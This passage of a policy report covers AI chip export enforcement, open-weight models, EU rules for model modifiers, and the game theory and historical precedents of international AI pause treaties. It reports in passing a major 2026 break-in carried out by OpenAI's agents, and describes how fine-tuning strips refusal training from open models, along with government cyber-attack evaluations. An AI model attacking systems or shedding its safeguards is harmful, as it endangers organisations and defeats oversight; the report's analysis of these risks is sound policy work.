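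### Money for enforcement and checks on location

Burnham writes that the federal government spent $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025, less than 5 per cent of the value of the goods in the Supermicro case. Congress has since added $44 million to BIS's funding, and the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for the 2027 financial year. According to Gerut, the request would double the export control workforce.

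More staff would help, but the Megaspeed case suggests that money is not the only problem. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at all the boxes. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later. Its agents had investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after contact from Nvidia's lawyers. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

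Congress could also pay for information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their evidence, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. The bill still needed a vote in the House.

Location checks could reveal missing chips much sooner. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips after export. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes three methods that the bill would allow:

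- inspections of the sites where the chips should be;
- sworn declarations by the companies that hold them;
- signals that a chip sends to report its position when it connects to a network.

Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, according to MIT Technology Review. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

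The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives never put it in writing. But the company's actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for American government audits.

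By 4 December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had also agreed to attach two other measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
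- The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment.

Support for chip controls had been growing before the Megaspeed scandal. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require more export licences, despite opposition from the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

Location checks would not show who is using a chip remotely, so they could not replace checks on a data centre's customers. The Chip Security Act would also not let the government switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. That could make a stolen chip much less useful, but Baker and colleagues' warning about devices that can switch chips off would also apply to this system. Neither system would do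 much about the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

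## Open models, copied models and small-scale experiments

People who can't afford thousands of chips can still use models that others have trained. They can run or fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machine, or connect it to agent software, which lets it carry out long tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Other developers copy a closed model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Few of these people come near the compute thresholds in the rules for frontier developers, so those rules mostly do not cover them.

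Running an open-weight model costs little. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

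Attackers have the same access to open models as hobbyists. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

### Disputes over distillation

American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, alleged in April 2026 that China was taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction companies found guilty of it. But The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had so far not punished the developers.

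In October the State Department did sanction five Chinese entities, including the AI firm Shanghai Zhisuan, over a different accusation. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the case concerned trade secrets taken from Google, where the firm's founder, Linwei Ding, used to work. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI companies owed their progress to long-term investment and had not stolen anything. Distillation is harder to treat as theft, because the copier uses answers that the model's developer sold to it and does not access the developer's files, though using the answers this way may breach the contract.

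Developers can also make their models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy its Claude models in October and changed its service to make their reasoning harder to extract. People outside the companies cannot easily check how much copying took place or how much it helped.

The effect of any limit on frontier models depends on how open models catch up. If they catch up mainly by copying, a pause by the leading companies would soon slow open developers too, because they would have nothing better to copy. If they catch up mainly through their developers' own research, the pause would let them close the gap.

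### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Compute thresholds give little warning that an open model is close behind, because a later model can nearly match an earlier one with much less training compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Epoch AI estimates that it used about one eleventh of the training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

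UK AISI compared each open model with closed models of similar hacking skill and counted the months between their releases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison for general ability. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

| Tester | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
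| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and found that the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's four months would give nearly eight. The post also warns that some of the outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than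 it is.

The ranking also depends on who runs the test. Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but Epoch AI's broader index puts it six to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch's index is probably the better guide, because a developer can choose which results to publish.

A delay in months does not show how large the difference in ability is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model, which Moonshot released in July, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. On a test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by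 a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's failure on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the two institutes conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems once someone has given it a way in.

UK AISI describes the delay as time to prepare. Defenders with early access to a strong closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an equally strong model becomes available without safeguards. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace a vulnerable system and starts the day the closed model appears. With a delay of 4 to 7 months, attackers with open models would have the last 5 to 8 months of that year to exploit the old system.

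A head start is less useful against flaws that nobody has found yet. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw, and users are exposed until they receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to deliver updates faster, however far behind the open models are.

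Restrictions on closed models can also use up the head start. When the Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, defenders who relied on the model lost about two and a half weeks. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that such restrictions were making companies more interested in open models. This is a form of displacement, since customers move to models the restriction does not cover.

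### What the law asks of someone who alters a model

European law exempts developers who publish their models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, or if they collect personal data in return for access, unless the data are used only for security. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

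Until recently, that last limit excluded few open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest Chinese models have since reached about 2 × 10^25, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so more of them should now fall into the stricter category.

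People who alter someone else's model are subject to the one-third rule mentioned earlier, which the Commission set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier becomes a provider above

3 × 10^25 / 3 = 10^25 FLOP

This amount of compute equals the law's threshold for systemic risk. It would cost about $14 million if the chips ran as fast as Meta's did and each cost two dollars an hour. It is also ten times the most that Prime Intellect could have used to train INTELLECT-3.

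Someone who modifies a model often does not know how much compute the original took to train. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if they cannot estimate it, the figure is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million |
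| Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.7 million |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $46,000 |

Under the last row, a university group that spends $50,000 modifying a poorly documented small model could acquire duties that a company spending $13 million modifying the model in the first row would avoid. The group's duties would be light because they cover only the modification. But a company that crossed the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model would take on all the safety duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

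The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is only an indicator, and it can be a poor one. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. If an outside team had achieved this with less than a third of the original compute, the usual compute test would have given the team no provider duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it takes. Z.ai's duties for the original model therefore continue.

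The European Commission set a high threshold so that those who modify a model would become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A lower threshold would cover many harmless projects, which the Commission would struggle to find.

Most other places have no comparable rule. California counts fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but sets no share of the original compute at which a modifier becomes responsible. Chinese rules cover someone who offers an altered model to the public but not someone who keeps it for private use. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. In Europe, Anysphere's duties as a modifier would depend on how much training it added. In the United States, the main official reaction was a letter from two congressmen investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI.

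### How long safeguards last

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how others use the model or repair its safeguards later. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that someone with access to the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Several recent models had weak safeguards even before anyone altered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals barely slowed the testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they let it help develop attacks on software. These results concern hacking, where defenders make many of the same requests as attackers, so they do not show how the models would handle requests about biological weapons. They also do not measure how well safeguards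 built with more effort would survive changes to the model.

### Controls before and after publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can withhold the model from everyone. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model, and acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used it after release. Two weeks is short compared with a delay of several months, but it gave some defenders a chance to look for flaws first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for opening access to everyone.

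Governments have done little to control this decision. The White House's voluntary review reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. China proposed more in October 2026, when its commerce ministry published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights of leading models. ChinaTalk lists three tests, any of which would be enough:

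- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had;
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or some other measure.

GLM-5.3, the open model that Epoch AI ranked highest for hacking, has only 320 billion parameters, so only the third test could cover it. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source exports. If it grants them freely, the rule may delay few releases. Developers must already register some exports, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted in November that the scope of this requirement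 was unsettled. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a model after it has been published. Removal makes the model harder for casual users to find and may stop some people from downloading it. It does not affect existing copies, which people can share privately or upload elsewhere.

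Cloud companies can refuse to run a dangerous model or suspend a customer who misuses one, and the customer checks described earlier would help them do so. They have no influence over someone who runs a model on a private machine. The fewer chips a model needs, the more of its users run it this way.

Governments can also restrict their own use of AI models. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and outside services that use its models, because they might send sensitive data to China. Officials were also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. Such measures may protect data and reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do not hinder an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights.

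Laws against hacking, fraud and weapons apply whichever model a criminal used. They are the least intrusive control on this list because they don't restrict harmless users. But police must identify the attacker, who may live abroad, and by then the damage has already happened. An attacker with few assets can't pay compensation for it.

Defences can reduce the harm without identifying anyone. Companies that make DNA to order can compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones, whether the customer learned the design from a model or a textbook. Screening misses orders placed with companies that do not do it, and hacking requires a different defence, which is fixing software flaws quickly. Defences also have to work in thousands of organisations, many of which have little money for security.

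### Reasons to leave small projects alone

Safety research depends partly on open weights. UK AISI's Model Transparency team uses them because some experiments require looking inside a model or changing it. Outside researchers can also audit an open model without the developer's permission and publish an unfavourable result without risking their access. If every fine-tuning project needed a licence, these researchers would have to go through the same approval process as people with much worse intentions.

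Open models also helped defenders in the largest break-in of 2026. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. He thinks developers should not publish models with dangerous abilities at all. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue on the value of a model that defenders control. But developers of closed models could meet much of that need by giving verified defenders access in advance, without also giving it to attackers.

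Open models also help with privacy and competition. A doctor or lawyer can run one without sending confidential files to another company, and a supplier cannot withdraw the model or change it without warning. Open models are also cheap. The three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese, although that is only one platform. A rule that made open models scarce would leave more customers dependent on the few companies that California and Europe regulate most closely.

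Most of these benefits do not require the newest abilities. A lawyer summarising contracts can use last year's model, and so can many safety researchers. This favours restricting only the publication of the most dangerous models, rather than what people do with ordinary ones. This argument is weaker for defenders, who may need a model as good as the attacker's.

### Gene-edited babies and PGP

Governments have dealt with individuals who ignored limits on research before. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade such pregnancies but carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues.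 China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could lawfully send abroad. The government relaxed its controls on encryption later in 1996 and again in 2000.

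He needed a laboratory, a fertility clinic, willing parents and several colleagues, any of whom could have refused or reported him. He also revealed the experiment himself because he wanted recognition. The punishment could not undo the births, but it gave other scientists who had careers and licences to lose a strong reason not to repeat the experiment. Someone who alters a model on a private machine may need no one's help and may not want recognition, so the threat of punishment would deter them less.

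PGP could be copied as easily as an open-weight model can, so prosecuting its author would not have removed existing copies. The export controls also burdened many banks and ordinary people, who needed encryption as much as criminals did. A model that can break into networks is much more useful for attacking a hospital than a program that protects messages, so the failure of those controls does not prove that publishing every model would be harmless.

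A government can also examine an open-weight model near the frontier before release if it has jurisdiction over the company publishing it. American authorities lacked this opportunity with PGP in 1991, because Zimmermann wrote the first version largely by himself and they had little chance of learning about it before release. Open-weight models near the frontier still start from a large pre-training run, and only a few companies publish them. In 2026, the Chinese government usually had jurisdiction over the companies that published the leading open models.

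## Agreements between countries that do not trust each other

Only the Chinese and American governments can stop training runs in their respective countries. Each might hold back its own developers if the other did the same, but would gain more by cheating while the other complied. Game theorists treat this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to earlier choices.

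### When restraint pays

Suppose two countries agree to limit training. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units and cover everything a government cares about, including safety, security and money. Each quarter (three months), a country receives

- 3 if both countries comply;
- 5 if it cheats and the other has not noticed;
- 1 if both race openly.

When one country catches the other cheating, it abandons the agreement and both race from then on. Let k be the number of quarters before that happens. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next quarter. A country that always complies earns

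3 / (1 − d)

in total, and one that cheats earns

[5 × (1 − d^k) + 1 × d^k] / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4 × d^k, or

d^k ≥ 0.5

If d is 0.9, six quarters give 0.53 and seven give 0.48, so the agreement holds only if the other country responds within six quarters. A more patient government, with d at 0.95, would still comply if the response took 13 quarters. A government with d at 0.8 would comply only if the response came within three quarters. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the agreement will last, has a low d.

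Governments have to respond to a violation by the deadline, so the time spent finding it and debating the evidence both count. If inspectors need four quarters to find a violation and governments argue about the evidence for another three, the response will miss the deadline.

Random inspections relax the requirement somewhat. If inspectors have the same chance h of discovering the cheating every quarter, the agreement holds when

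h ≥ (1 − d) / d

which is about 11 per cent when d is 0.9. Inspectors would then take nine quarters on average, but a cheater would risk discovery in the first one.

A permanent race is a severe punishment for cheating, and inspectors will sometimes accuse a country wrongly. If cheating is detected quickly, a shorter race is enough to deter it. When the response comes after one quarter of cheating, the race needs to last only two quarters, after which both countries can return to the agreement. The race must last eight quarters if the response takes four, and 21 quarters if it takes six.

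### Leads that nobody can reverse

The game assumes that a cheater's payoff falls back to 1 once the other country responds. If the cheater gains a decisive lead before then, it may keep its advantage, and the later response does not deter it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how long a country has to respond during a pause in development.

In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it cheats from the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. It takes longer than six because the follower had been learning from the leader's new discoveries, and it has less to learn as it catches up. Because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, a follower that starts cheating after a year of full compliance would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries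 is the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as long to react.

A shorter deadline requires more inspection, and neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, the pause is no longer worthwhile once the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause holds |
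|---|---|
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
| No change | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |

The months are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and costs himself, some without evidence to guide him. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but in his simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. His broader finding, that a pause becomes harder to police each year if it lets chips accumulate, is more reliable than the dates.

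Deterring a violation is also much easier than preventing one. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one time in ten would take six times as much inspection, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

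### Changing payoffs and other countries

Let C be the payoff from complying, T the payoff from undetected cheating and R the payoff from an open race. The condition becomes

d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

If AI becomes more valuable and T rises from 5 to 9, governments must respond within two quarters instead of six. If they decide that a race is more dangerous and R falls from 1 to −3, they can take 13 quarters. Evidence of danger therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, if both governments believe it.

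But a race can be so dangerous that nobody believes a threat to resume it. In one version of Gan's model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather fall behind than race, and the follower knows this. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made racing safer. Four months later, the agreement ends anyway because the catch-up time has fallen.

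Larger agreements need a penalty that falls mainly on the cheater, such as sanctions. If one small country in a group of 20 cheats, the other 19 are unlikely to resume a race that would leave each of them worse off by 2 a quarter. Members also have to deal with countries that never joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

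### Three designs for a treaty

Scher and colleagues, all at MIRI, wrote the strictest proposal, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, so Prime Intellect would have needed permission for its first round of fine-tuning. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid research into better training methods, because such research would keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. This is a heavy restriction on science, and Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea.

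A joint technical body would run the inspections, while American and Chinese intelligence agencies made their own checks. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. After a violation, a council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

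The council's serious weakness is that it decides by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The other country could still act alone, but its strongest option would be to attack a nuclear-armed country. Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about regulators that have only drastic sanctions applies here too.

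Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a much higher limit in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each government would license training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would rise over time. A developer would first have to show that a run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant must. An international agency would check that each government's system worked. The plan would not affect most developers, but it relies on national regulators to be strict with companies even though their governments may want those companies to beat their competitors.

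Belfield would back the licences with an agreement on chips. Only states whose systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Countries could apply the same condition to companies, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

| | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Licences above 10^26 FLOP | Chips for certified states |
|---|---|---|---|
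| Who inspects | A joint technical body, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies | National regulators, with an international agency checking their work | The agency, using a chip register and random audits |
| What follows a breach | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The regulator halts the run and may penalise the company | The state can no longer import advanced chips |
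| What happens to states that stay out | No AI chips or chip-making equipment, and possibly sanctions or force | Nothing, unless the chip agreement also applies | No imports of advanced chips |

### Reasons to join and ways to leave

Access to chips is a strong incentive because countries need chips to run models as well as to train them. Chip suppliers are also easier to organise than suppliers of nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

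The incentive is weakest for China, whose membership matters most after that of the United States. China is building its own chip industry, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it could buy under licence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, an offer of better chips would still be worth a great deal to China, but less each year. Refusing to supply new chips also doesn't affect those a country already has, so it could import what it needs and then break the rules.

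Countries without frontier developers would give up little by joining, and may care more about cheap access to computing power than about the limit. A state that wanted to attract developers trying to escape the rules elsewhere would be harder to persuade, and members would probably have to threaten sanctions as well as offer rewards.

Every government will want the right to leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If leaving is too hard, a government whose view of the risks has changed may break the agreement instead. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would give members time to react if an outsider suddenly acquired enough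 chips to compete.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to remove or disable its large clusters during that time. That protects the remaining members much better, if the departing country cooperates. But a country that has decided to race has little reason to give up its clusters first, and a country that expects to want to leave may never sign.

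A treaty also needs a way to end once AI is safe enough. Finke found that older arms-control and environmental treaties give little guidance, since none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. He suggests a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation specifies when development can resume. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the wait preparing for a larger race.

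### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. From 1990, members could not import CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries. A fund, which has since received more than $4 billion, helped developing countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

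By 2010, the treaty had banned the production of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, for nearly all purposes. But in 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

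The cheating took more than five years to discover, far longer than the six quarters in the game, yet the treaty survived. This was probably because the factories profited from the cheating, while the Chinese government gained almost nothing from cheaper insulating foam and could stop them without giving up any strategic advantage. A secret training run, however, might be a government's own project, with much more at stake.

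A chip agreement could most directly copy the protocol's limits on trade with countries that have not joined. Detection is much harder to copy, because CFC-11 drifts across borders, where foreign scientists can measure it without permission, while a training run leaves no such trace in the air. Makers of refrigerators and foam could also switch to other chemicals, but a country that gives up a more capable model may have no substitute.

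### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, could veto any action against itself. An AI council that acted only by consensus would have the same flaw, because any member could block action against itself.

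The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the programme, employed about 30,000 people by some accounts. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

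Biopreparat shows the risk of relying too heavily on whistleblowers. If each of its 30,000 employees had independently had even a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, someone would almost certainly have done so early on. But secrecy and fear affected all of them at once, and the first important defector did not reach the West until 1989.

A frontier training run should be easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, which can use much the same equipment as a vaccine plant. Inspectors can look for thousands of scarce chips and the power they consume. Training runs become harder to find as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

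### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted IAEA inspectors, but they checked only the material and sites Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been visiting for years.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take samples there. Each country has to accept it separately, and more than 140 have. Inspection systems can improve after a failure, but it took six years to agree on this change, and in Gan's example two years are enough to make a pause unworkable.

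The IAEA also sets its deadlines for detecting diverted material according to how quickly a country could turn it into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI agency could similarly inspect the largest clusters most often. But it would have to lower the amount of computing power it counts as enough to train a dangerous model as training methods improved, whereas the IAEA can keep counting 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

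The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons and asked the others not to acquire any. An AI treaty would have to restrain the leading countries themselves, which is much more to ask. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of even the easier nuclear bargain and built weapons. North Korea left and tested one in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it stop. Most people still consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low. It would have failed four times by the standard of Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence even once.

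### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and met again in September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The announcement did not define an incident or say what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

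China's account of the talks emphasised preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that the countries would next compare methods of testing advanced models and set up the warning channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

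Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, only in launching a "major military operation". The second version would leave many smaller attacks to machines, and inspectors would have nothing to check under either version.

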